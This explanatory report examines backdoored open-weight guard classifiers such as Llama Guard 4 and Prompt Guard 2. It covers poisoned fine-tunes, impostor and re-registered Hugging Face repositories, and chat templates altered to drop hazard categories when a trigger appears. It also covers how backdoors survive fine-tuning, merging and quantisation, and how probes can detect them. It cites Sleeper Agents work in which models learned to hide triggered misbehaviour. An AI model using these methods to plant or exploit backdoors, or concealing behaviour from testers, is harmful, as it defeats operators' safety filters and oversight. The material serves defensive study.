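Making a backdoored derivative is cheap. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She spent about an hour and less than $100 fine-tuning an open-weight model with ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, as Lelle also found.

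Paxton-Fear's result shows that cost won't stop a determined individual. It is weak evidence of how many poisoned examples it would take to backdoor a guard model, because her model wrote code, and the Digital Trends article doesn't name the model or report how much clean data she used. She also controlled the fine-tuning. An attacker who does can publish a backdoored model, but still has to get other people to install it.

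Compressed copies give an attacker another way to distribute a backdoor. Quantising compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights take up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-precision weights and rely on volunteers to make the compressed files that most people run. As of April 2026, they counted more than 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and template into one file.

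Whoever makes a quantised copy could fine-tune the model first. The operator can't expect the copy's weights to match the original's, since quantising changes nearly all of them. If a few verdicts also change, the operator will probably assume that quantising caused it.

### Misleading and reused names

In May 2026, an attacker spread malware through a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal data in text. OpenAI had released the genuine model in April as openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

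The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The security company HiddenLayer found the malware on 7 May. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository displayed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, enough to put it at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

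Nobody can infer from those totals how many people ran the malware. But the case shows that an attacker can get an impostor to the top of a major site's rankings, and that a tool people install for protection can serve as bait. HiddenLayer reported malicious code, not a learned backdoor, but the same disguise would work for a backdoored guard model. A malware scan would find nothing, and users would only have to load the model normally, without running a strange script.

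Software can download the wrong model even when it uses the correct name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, and software often downloads it by those names alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register an account name after its owner deletes the account. The new owner can then upload a different model under the same names.

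After the original owner deletes the account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the old name, which may alert the operator. If the owner transferred the models to another account before deleting the old one, downloads continue because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the operator's software downloads the attacker's model instead.

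Unit 42 demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. The team registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to its own servers. When it deployed the models through the two services, it gained access to the environments they ran in. It also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could re-register. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for such models daily and blocks their deployment.

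These tests show that an attacker can replace a model under its existing name on a major platform. Unit 42 used executable code to make the effect visible, but an attacker could replace the weights in the same way. Meta's account still exists, so nobody else can register its name. The danger is greater for an operator who depends on a fine-tune from an individual or small company that may later close its account, unless the operator's software loads only one fixed version.

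### Changing the verdict without changing the weights

The template that adds the hazard list to a user's text before Llama Guard reads it is a small program distributed with the model. If T is the template and F is the calculation that the weights perform, the classifier f from the earlier sections is

f(x) = F(T(x))

An attacker can therefore change f by changing T without changing F. Suppose the normal template lists fourteen hazards, and an altered one omits a hazard whenever the trigger is present. The model may then label a text that violates only the missing category "safe", which is correct under the policy it received. Developers can make similar changes for legitimate reasons. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* describes options for replacing hazard categories or excluding some of them through the template.

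Let T* be the altered template. For every text x without the trigger, T*(x) = T(x), so the model receives the same input as before. In the previous section, learned backdoors made some of the poisoned classifiers slightly less accurate on clean text or caused them to react to phrases that only resembled the trigger. An altered template need not have either side effect, and no test on trigger-free text can reveal it. But anyone who opens the template can read the added condition, including the trigger, whereas a learned trigger can't be read directly from a model's 12 billion weights.

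In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) demonstrated an attack of this kind for the company Pillar Security on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft chat model. The modified file worked normally for most requests, but its template added hidden instructions when a request was about certain topics. Fogel also found that the template shown on a model's Hugging Face page can differ from the one in the downloaded file. In June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates and not a vulnerability. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for downloading trusted models.

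Fogel and a larger team then measured the attack on 18 general-purpose chat models. One altered template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions when the trigger was present. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers used the trigger with a clean template, or the altered template without the trigger. In a smaller test on three of the models, the attack worked in all four programs the researchers used to run them. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, which also needs no training.

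None of the 18 models was a guard model, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work on Llama Guard. General chat models follow a wide range of instructions, whereas Llama Guard is trained to return a verdict, so it might still flag a familiar hazard that the template had left out. Guard models that reason from an operator's written policy may be more exposed, because their verdicts depend heavily on the text around the user's message. One of the 18 models was the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, on which OpenAI based the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The trigger cut the gpt-oss model's accuracy from 76% to 4%.

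The success of altered templates also varied by model. Fogel and colleagues used them to make AI agents take actions the attacker wanted, and succeeded in 61% and 69% of attempts on two models but only 19% on a third. The third model often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. An operator would have to test a particular guard model to know how it responds to an altered template.

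Prompt Guard depends on files other than its weights, though a chat template isn't one of them. The tokenizer, for example, splits text into the fragments that the model processes. Meta modified the tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2 to resist tricks such as unusual spacing. A copy with a different tokenizer could lose that protection even if every weight were correct.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that attackers have already used altered templates outside the laboratory. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün checked all of the roughly 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a combined 2,428 downloads. In one campaign, the template made the model ask users to run a command that would start a Windows trojan. In another, it passed hidden instructions to coding agents. One attacker changed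 the templates only after the models had been online for days, so operators who had checked an early copy would have needed to check later downloads too.

The figures come from one researcher, who also promotes a tool for detecting such files, and they need independent confirmation. If they are right, altered templates are a real method of attack but still a rare one, at about one repository in 650,000.

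### Has anyone used a backdoored guard model in an attack?

These incidents involve malware, substituted files, altered templates and a code-writing model. None is a confirmed case of a deployed guard model with a learned backdoor. To use a backdoored derivative against an operator, an attacker would have to plant the backdoor, make the model look trustworthy, get the operator to install it and then send text containing the trigger. Researchers or criminals have shown that each of the first three steps is possible, though on different models. The last step may be the easiest, because guard models process text from people the operator doesn't trust.

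The lack of a confirmed case would be weak evidence of safety even after a thorough search. Security companies scan shared models, but mostly for malicious code. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden data. Neither method would detect a rule that a model had learned in its weights. Victims may not notice such a rule either, because Llama Guard 4 already misses many harmful texts without a trigger.

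A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose that someone puts the chance of a backdoored guard model being in use somewhere at 20%, and thinks that the public would have heard about it with a probability of only 5%. The absence of a report should then lower the estimate to

0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) = 19.2%

If such an attack had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate to 2.4%. The 5% figure is a guess, but a chance near 5% is more plausible than 90% for an attack that leaves so little trace.

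A stronger reason to think these attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants to get a single harmful request past Llama Guard can reword it until it works, without tampering with the supply chain. The criminals in the Privacy Filter case targeted passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which they could turn directly into money. A backdoor in a guard model makes more sense for attackers who need reliable long-term access or want to block a competitor's name without anyone noticing, and there are probably fewer of them.

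### Are closed classifiers safer?

A closed classifier runs on its developer's servers. Customers send it text and receive a verdict, but they never get the weights. Outsiders can't replace its template or re-upload a poisoned copy. The developer can also fix a fault for every customer at once. With an open model, removing a bad file from Hugging Face doesn't protect people who have already downloaded it.

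Closed classifiers still need training data, which people inside the company can change. Bowers and colleagues backdoored an internal Anthropic classifier, among others. Customers of a closed classifier cannot examine its weights or training data, and might not know when the developer replaces the model. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can also introduce poisoned data themselves, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

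Open weights help attackers as well as defenders. When Meta released the first Prompt Guard, it warned that attackers could use the published model to find inputs that fool it. But publishing Llama Guard 4 also allowed Huang and colleagues to run their experiments on it. Operators of an open model can read its template, compare two releases on the same texts, retrain it on data they trust, and keep a copy that no outside party can change. Unit 42 recommends checking such a copy and then storing it for sensitive systems.

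These advantages depend on someone examining the model's weights, and few operators have the time or skill to do so. Even so, an operator who downloads Llama Guard directly from Meta, keeps that copy and doesn't fine-tune it faces much the same supply-chain risks as the customer of a closed classifier, namely poisoned training data and a dishonest insider. Most of the extra exposure comes from other people's derivatives, copies and templates, which an operator can choose not to use.

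## Do fine-tuned derivatives inherit a backdoor?

Fine-tuned derivatives sometimes inherit a backdoor. In published experiments, fine-tuning on clean data has removed some backdoors completely and left others working every time. The outcome depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, what the later training data contains and how much the training changes the weights. No study appears to have measured whether derivatives of a backdoored Llama Guard or Prompt Guard inherit the backdoor, so the evidence comes from other models, some of which resemble guard models in design or purpose.

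### Three routes through a family tree

A derivative can inherit a backdoor from a poisoned parent. Even if its parent is clean, it can acquire one from a poisoned adapter or fine-tuning dataset. If several developers reuse the same poisoned dataset, models with no common parent can learn the same backdoor.

The diagram shows parts of two real model families, with an invented company's derivative added to each. The branches show which model came from which, and a plus sign marks the data that went into a model. Nothing suggests that any of the real models or datasets is poisoned.

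```
Llama 4 Scout (general-purpose model)
└── Llama Guard 4                + data reused from Llama Guard 3
    ├── quantised copy
    └── Company A's fine-tune    + public dataset D

DeBERTa (general-purpose encoder)
└── Prompt Guard 2               + public and synthetic data
    ├── Johnnyagah's fine-tune   + three public datasets
    └── Company B's adapter      + public dataset D
```

If Prompt Guard 2 had a backdoor, Johnnyagah's fine-tune and Company B's adapter could both inherit it, because they depend on its weights. The Llama Guard branch would be unaffected. Company B could check every example in dataset D and still end up with a backdoored classifier.

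Now suppose that Prompt Guard 2 is clean but one of Johnnyagah's three datasets is poisoned. The backdoor starts in Johnnyagah's fine-tune, and neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Company B's adapter has it. But anyone who fine-tunes Johnnyagah's model further starts from a backdoored model. If they check only that the model descends from Meta's, they will miss the fine-tune that introduced the backdoor.

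If two companies fine-tune their guard models on the same poisoned dataset, both models get the backdoor, even if they have different base models and architectures. If an operator runs two guard models from different families so that one will catch what the other misses, the same trigger may therefore get past both.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the second route in the attacks on Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 described earlier, which started from Meta's clean releases. They poisoned an automatic update process in which the operator collects jailbreaks that got past the classifier, has another model write variations of each one, and trains the classifier on the results. Each jailbreak became about three training examples, so an attacker needed to submit only 18 doctored jailbreaks to poison about 1% of the training set. An operator with a clean parent and no outside adapter could therefore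 unknowingly plant a backdoor in its own classifier. If the next update starts from those weights, the new version has a poisoned parent.

In Lelle's experiment, a small test of the third route, three base models from two developers learned a backdoor from the same poisoned dataset, though one learned it unreliably. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model responded to different parts of the trigger phrase, so the attacker's exact phrase would tend to get past both classifiers, but variations on it might get past only one.

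### Why clean training may not remove the rule

The toy classifier from earlier, with its score s = h + w·r, shows why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The weight w belongs to the trigger, r is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and h is the ordinary evidence of harm. For each training example, fine-tuning moves w against the gradient

∂ℓ/∂w = (p − y)·r

where p is the classifier's probability of "unsafe" and y is 1 for an example labelled unsafe and 0 for one labelled safe. A clean example without the trigger has r = 0, so its gradient is zero. If the attacker has pushed w to −8, a million such examples will leave it at −8. Only text containing the trigger can correct w, and attackers choose triggers that ordinary text rarely contains.

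Training texts that happen to contain the trigger will weaken the backdoor only if some of them are harmful and correctly labelled. For a harmful text with h = 4 that contains the trigger, the backdoored classifier gives p = 1.8%. If the text is labelled "unsafe", the gradient is −0.98, close to the largest possible magnitude, and training raises w quickly. For a harmless text with h = −4 that contains the trigger and is labelled "safe", p and the gradient are both almost zero, so training barely changes w.

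With a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that scales each change to a weight), about 50 updates on the harmful text would raise w from −8 to −4, where the classifier begins to flag the text again. Only ten such examples, each used five times, would be enough. But the operator doesn't know what the trigger is, which makes this difficult.

The backdoor can also weaken while w stays the same. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident about harmful texts in general, h rises. At h = 9, the triggered text scores 9 − 8 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of "unsafe", so the classifier flags it.

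In a real model, the weights that detect the trigger also process ordinary text, so clean training can disturb the backdoor by accident. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give a formula for the effect of one small step of fine-tuning:

change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

L_P is the model's loss on triggered texts with the attacker's labels, so a low L_P means a strong backdoor. L_FT is the loss on the user's clean data, and η is the learning rate. The dot product in brackets is positive when similar weight changes would reduce both losses, in which case clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the dot product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, as for w in the toy classifier, the backdoor's strength doesn't change. An attacker who can guess roughly what the user will train on can try to avoid the negative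 case.

### Early evidence from toxicity classifiers

Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT, the same general type of encoder as Prompt Guard. They planted a backdoor in the published model's weights, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. One task was to label posts as toxic or not, which is close to what a guard model does. They measured how often the fine-tuned classifier labelled toxic posts containing the trigger as harmless.

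The attacker might have the exact dataset the user would later train on, or only a different toxicity dataset, such as Jigsaw or a collection of Twitter posts. The researchers compared simple poisoning with poisoning designed to survive fine-tuning. They also tried gentle fine-tuning and a more aggressive kind with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Data the attacker had | Simple poisoning, gentle fine-tuning | Simple poisoning, aggressive fine-tuning | Durable version, gentle fine-tuning | Durable version, aggressive fine-tuning |
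|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own dataset | 99% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Jigsaw | 74% | 57% | 97% | 82% |
| Twitter posts | 80% | 50% | 100% | 91% |

A classifier made from clean BERT missed 7% of the same posts after gentle fine-tuning and 14% after aggressive fine-tuning, so every figure in the table reflects a substantial backdoor. The classifiers with the durable version of the backdoor scored about as well as the clean one on ordinary posts, so a user who tested only on ordinary posts would not have noticed it.

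The other two tasks gave more mixed results. On sentiment classification, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, aggressive fine-tuning cut the durable backdoor's success from about 100% to between 50% and 63%. On spam detection, the durable version succeeded 58% of the time when the attacker had the user's dataset, while simple poisoning ruined the classifier's accuracy on ordinary email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam was difficult because it contains such strong, obvious signals. In terms of the toy classifier, those emails have a high h, so the trigger has more evidence to outweigh.

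Triggers can be real words as well as meaningless strings. In one sentiment experiment, the names of five technology companies worked as triggers 100% of the time after fine-tuning. But Kurita and colleagues expect common words to make poor triggers, because the user's data will contain them and fine-tuning on it will overwrite the backdoor.

These results are six years old, and BERT is far smaller and simpler than Llama Guard 4. The results are more relevant to Prompt Guard, a small encoder that users fine-tune in much the same way. But Kurita and colleagues started with a general-purpose model, whereas Prompt Guard is already trained for its task and may need less retraining, which would presumably disturb a backdoor less.

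The best-known later work on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US government research programme on backdoors, such backdoors can resist supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Sometimes this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. These results are for models that generate text, and they don't show how often a backdoor survives an operator's routine fine-tuning of a classifier.

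### Newer tests give opposite results for different backdoors

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of planting a backdoor in three small language models. The trigger made a model refuse to answer when asked whether a review was positive. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on correctly labelled reviews without the trigger. This is the nearest published equivalent to an operator fine-tuning a guard model on more safety examples, because the later training covers the same task as the backdoor.

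The table gives attack success before and after that clean fine-tuning.

| How the researchers planted the backdoor | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple data poisoning | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Poisoning with a trigger chosen for immediate strength | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
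| Poisoning designed to survive fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Clean fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor completely or almost completely. The backdoor from simple poisoning disappeared from the larger Qwen model, where it had worked less than half the time before fine-tuning, and almost disappeared from the Llama model. On the smallest model, it still worked 70% of the time after fine-tuning. Someone relying on fine-tuning to clean a model could not have told whether it had worked without knowing the trigger.

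Direct editing initially produced a weaker backdoor, but clean training hardly affected it on two of the three models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that editing attacks were less effective on modern open models than on older ones. Poisoning designed to survive clean training is the greater threat when an attacker needs a trigger that works nearly every time.

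That version of the attack uses a trigger for which the attacker's loss and the clean loss have similar gradients, the positive case in Kurita and colleagues' formula. On a scale from −1 to 1, Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.60 for the durable backdoor and 0.20 for the simple one that fell from 100% to 70%. The durable backdoor's higher score fits the formula, but the simple backdoor's decline doesn't, since any positive value should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula describes only one small training step, while gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues also measured similarity only in the model's last layer. Gradient similarity may help explain why one backdoor outlasts another, but it can't yet be used to predict whether a particular backdoor will survive.

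The team then trained the same models further on mathematics and programming, with some of the clean reviews mixed in. The durable backdoor still worked 99% to 100% of the time. The success rate of the trigger chosen for immediate strength fell from 91% to 15% on the smallest model and from 77% to 29% on the Llama model, which supports the idea that a backdoor fades as updates accumulate. But on the larger Qwen model, it rose from 4% to 17%. That rise may be noise, but it suggests that a low rate after one round of fine-tuning may not be permanent.

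### Keeping old skills can keep the backdoor

Developers who fine-tune a model often mix in examples from its previous task so that it doesn't forget that task. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out of the second round of training, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%, and the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. With the reviews mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked 100% of the time. Freezing some of the weights, another way to prevent forgetting, kept accuracy on reviews even higher, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time.

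Operators of guard models face the same trade-off. A bank that fine-tunes Llama Guard to recognise fraud will still want the model to catch threats and weapons requests, so the bank has good reason to mix general safety examples into the training data or to change as few weights as possible. Either choice could also preserve an inherited backdoor.

The durable backdoor made one of the three models worse at mathematics. After the second round, the larger Qwen model solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a clean model with the same training. There was no such gap in the other two models. An operator would be unlikely to notice the gap without a clean copy for comparison.

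Fine-tuning a model for a different task may weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input met a length condition. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the news articles was 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent.

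In an encoder such as Prompt Guard, a small final layer produces the verdict, and a developer who wants different labels can replace that layer with a newly trained one. This removes the backdoor if it is entirely in the old layer. But in Huang and colleagues' poisoned Llama Guard 4, the trigger changed how the model represented the text before the model reached a verdict. If a poisoned encoder works the same way, a new final layer would receive numbers that make the triggered text look harmless, and would probably label it safe. Nobody seems to have tested this on a guard model.

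Further training can also change what a backdoor does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026; not the Huang who attacked Llama Guard) tested whether a defender could overwrite an unknown backdoor with a known one. The researchers trained a second backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter model that used software tools and already had one backdoor. Across 115 experiments, this training erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the original backdoor survived in full, survived in part or was "rerouted", meaning that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action.

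That wasn't clean fine-tuning, so the 56% figure doesn't apply to an ordinary derivative. Rerouting is still relevant to inheritance, because a derivative can respond to its parent's trigger in a way the parent never did. A test that looks only for the parent's original misbehaviour could miss this. When attackers had planted two to four backdoors together, the second round of training erased each one only about 36% of the time. In one model whose original backdoor no longer worked, the researchers found traces of trigger recognition in the middle layers.

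Attackers' methods are still improving. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to make an existing backdoor more durable without changing its trigger. It studies coding models that their users train further, first on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends partly on the attacker's effort, and results for simple poisoning show what happens when that effort is small.

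### A backdoor that appears only after customisation

The experiments so far tested whether derivatives inherit a backdoor from a parent that already misbehaves when given the trigger. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers in which the parent shows no sign of the backdoor and only the customised version does.

The customisation is prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights frozen. Instead, the user trains a small addition to every input. For images, this can be a border of coloured pixels that steers a general classifier towards a new task, such as recognising ten kinds of object. (Despite the name, it has little in common with a prompt that a person types.)

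The attacker prepares for this by alternating between two steps. First, they learn a border much as a future user might. Then they hold that border fixed and train the model to give the attacker's answer when the border and the trigger appear together. They also train it on clean images so that it keeps working normally. The attacker then publishes the model, and the user learns a new border with clean data.

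With a learned border, the trigger produced the attacker's answer on CIFAR-10 images 98.7% of the time in a backdoored ResNet50, a standard model, compared with 12.4% in a clean one. Without any border, on the model's original task, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class 0.1% of the time, no more often than in a clean model, so a user who tested the downloaded parent with the actual trigger would have found nothing wrong.

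The poisoned model was also much better at the user's task. With a learned border, it classified 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 52% for the clean model, because the attacker's preparation had already taught it about such images. A user who compared the two models on this task would have picked the poisoned one. The poisoned model's accuracy on its original task fell from 76% to 72%.

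The attacker doesn't need the user's own data but does need to know the task fairly well. In a test on a smaller model, preparing the attack with a different collection of everyday photographs still gave 97.6% attack success on CIFAR-10. Preparing it with photographs of faces gave 79%, but the customised model then classified only 11.5% of clean images correctly, too few for anyone to deploy it. Yang and colleagues also say the attack may work less well if the user doesn't follow the attacker's instructions for matching the model's old labels to the new ones.

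Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the work as a laboratory demonstration, with no record of the attack in deployed systems. The demonstration shows that a clean test result for a parent model needn't hold for its derivatives, so an operator has to test the version they will run. Because it involved image models and a particular kind of customisation, it doesn't show that a text guard model could hide a backdoor until somebody fine-tuned it.

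### The missing experiment on Llama Guard and Prompt Guard

A simple experiment would settle whether fine-tuned derivatives of Meta's guard models inherit a backdoor. Researchers would take a poisoned Llama Guard 4, such as one of those Huang and colleagues made, fine-tune several copies on different clean datasets, as operators do, and measure attack success on each copy. They would also need to give a clean Llama Guard 4 the same training, because fine-tuning alone changes the miss rate.

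Until someone does this, the best guide is the work on same-task fine-tuning. In Cui and colleagues' tests of simple poisoning, results ranged from complete removal of the backdoor to 70% attack success, and a guard model's result could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. Kurita and colleagues found higher survival on toxicity detection, where at least half of triggered toxic posts got through in every test. If the attacker designed the backdoor to last, an operator should expect it to survive, since durable versions worked at least 82% of the time on toxicity detection. Cui and colleagues' durable backdoor worked at least 99% of the time after two rounds of training in their main tests, but its success rate fell to 67% on the larger Qwen model when the second round left out the clean reviews.

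### Adapters, merges, compressed copies and distilled models

Fine-tuning all the weights is only one way to make a derivative. The table shows what is known about whether each method passes on a poisoned parent's backdoor.

| How the derivative is made | Evidence on inheritance | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Tested only on other models, including toxicity classifiers | Ranges from complete removal to full survival |
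| Adapter | Tested only on other models | Survival is likely because the parent's weights stay frozen |
| Merging | No test on a guard model known | Weaker if the other model is clean |
| Quantisation | No test on a guard model known | A strong backdoor probably survives |
| Distillation | Tested only on other models, with the attacker in control | Depends mainly on whether the training text contains the trigger |

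An adapter adds its change to the parent's frozen weights, so a backdoor in those weights is still there after training. The adapter could cancel out the backdoor, but training on clean examples without the trigger does little to produce such a correction. An adapter is therefore probably at least as likely as a full fine-tune to keep a poisoned parent's backdoor, though no experiment has compared the two on a guard model.

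There is much better evidence for the reverse case, a poisoned adapter on a clean parent. Lelle's prompt-injection classifiers and the biology classifiers that Bowers and colleagues backdoored both used adapters, and both are guard models in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues list publishing poisoned adapters as one of four main ways to attack fine-tuned models. The operator can remove this kind of backdoor by unloading the adapter, which leaves the clean parent. If someone merges the adapter into the parent's weights and shares only the merged model, the operator needs another copy of the parent to do this.

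**Merging.** Some developers average the weights of two models of the same design, hoping to get the strengths of both. In the toy classifier, averaging a poisoned model with w = −8 and a clean one with w = 0 gives w = −4. For a harmful text with h = 4, the trigger then lowers the probability of "unsafe" to 50%, which is the threshold. The trigger would get a text past the merged classifier only if the evidence of harm were weaker than this. If the poisoned model contributed a quarter of the average, w would be −2, and the classifier would still give the same text with the trigger an 88% probability of "unsafe".

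If the two merged models are fine-tunes of the same poisoned parent, both could have w = −8, and their average would also be −8. Merging dilutes a backdoor only when the other model doesn't have it, so an operator would need to know the ancestry of both. Large models are not simple sums, and a real merge could behave quite differently. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge among attackers' aims.

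**Quantisation.** Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Suppose the rounding can move the toy classifier's w by up to 0.5 in either direction. A strong backdoor with w = −8 would end up between −8.5 and −7.5, and the probability of "unsafe" for the triggered text would be between 1.1% and 2.9%, so the classifier would still miss it. At w = −4, where the text is on the threshold, the same rounding would put the probability anywhere from 38% to 62%, so the classifier could give either verdict. Rounding isn't aimed at the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect it to remove one that works reliably.

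Lelle's experiments offer a little evidence on quantised models. Lelle trained the adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base that was already quantised, and the model learned the backdoor from 25 examples. Quantising the base evidently doesn't protect against a poisoned adapter. Lelle didn't test whether a backdoor survives when the model is quantised afterwards, as would happen if someone quantised a poisoned Llama Guard.

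In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student doesn't receive any of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can only reach it through the training examples. The TrojAI report describes an attack in which a small backdoored teacher passed its backdoor to a larger student with a success rate close to 100%. But the attacker ran the distillation to transfer the backdoor, and an operator who distils a guard model to get a smaller and faster one would do it differently.

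Suppose the operator collects ordinary texts, has the poisoned guard model label them, and trains a student on the labels. If none of the texts contains the trigger, a well-hidden backdoor will hardly affect the labels, and the student is unlikely to learn it. If an attacker can get triggered texts into the collection, the guard model will mislabel them. With 32 harmful texts containing the trigger and a backdoor that works 95% of the time, it would label about 30 of them safe, and a few dozen such examples have been enough to backdoor other classifiers. Huang, Puri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boisvert and colleagues of a similar weakness in models that use tools. The attacker poisoned the material that a teacher model worked on, and the student learned to leak data.

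## Can tests or inspection of the weights find a backdoor?

Tests or inspection of the weights can sometimes find a backdoor. Researchers have caught many of the simple backdoors they planted in their own models. They ran the model on candidate phrases, reconstructed the trigger, or looked for statistical traces in the weights or activations. But each method relies on some assumption about the trigger, the attacker's aim or the base model, and none can show that a model has no backdoor.

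### Why benchmarks miss the trigger

Ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor because their texts almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger phrase occurs by chance in one text in a million, a benchmark of 79,331 samples, the size of the comparison of 14 guard models described earlier, has about an 8% chance of containing it. The backdoor would then affect the result only if that text were harmful, and it would add one miss to the thousands that clean models make.

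An operator could instead search for the trigger by trying different strings in a harmful text, one at a time, until the verdict changes. The table shows how long this takes for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, on hardware that classifies 1,000 texts a second.

| Length of the trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all on one text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
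| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | About 4 months |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | About 3 billion years |

A real search would take longer. One changed verdict could be an ordinary error, so the operator would have to try each string on many texts.

The search becomes much easier if the backdoor also responds to text that only resembles the trigger. On the smaller Qwen model in Lelle's experiments, almost any phrase containing one rare token from the trigger activated the backdoor. An operator could therefore search for that one token instead of all four in the right order, which cuts the number of candidates from 10²⁰ to 10⁵.

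Inexact versions of a trigger can also activate backdoors in other models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often random subsets of a trigger's tokens activated the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded to partial triggers less often. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an operator can't predict how much of the trigger a particular backdoor will need.

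An attacker can also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, though in the experiments on constitutional classifiers, making a backdoor more selective took more poisoned examples.

### Probing with candidate phrases

Lelle built a detector that uses the backdoor's imprecision. The operator chooses a set of candidate phrases, called probes, and adds each one in turn to a set of harmful texts. For each probe p, the operator records r_p, the share of those texts that the classifier then labels safe. Two numbers summarise the results for m probes:

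mean = (1/m) Σ r_p

gap = (highest r_p) − mean

A large gap suggests a narrow backdoor, because one probe works far better than the rest, while a higher mean suggests a broad one, because many probes work. Lelle used 21 probes: the actual trigger, five phrases that shared its rare token, five with a similar form but without the token, and ten unrelated phrases. With 60 harmful texts, the test takes 1,260 classifications.

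| Poisoned examples in training | Highest rate for any probe | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 21 points |
| 20 | 53% | 9% | 44 points |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |

An adapter trained with five poisoned examples scored the same as the clean adapter, which was correct because the five examples had not produced a working backdoor.

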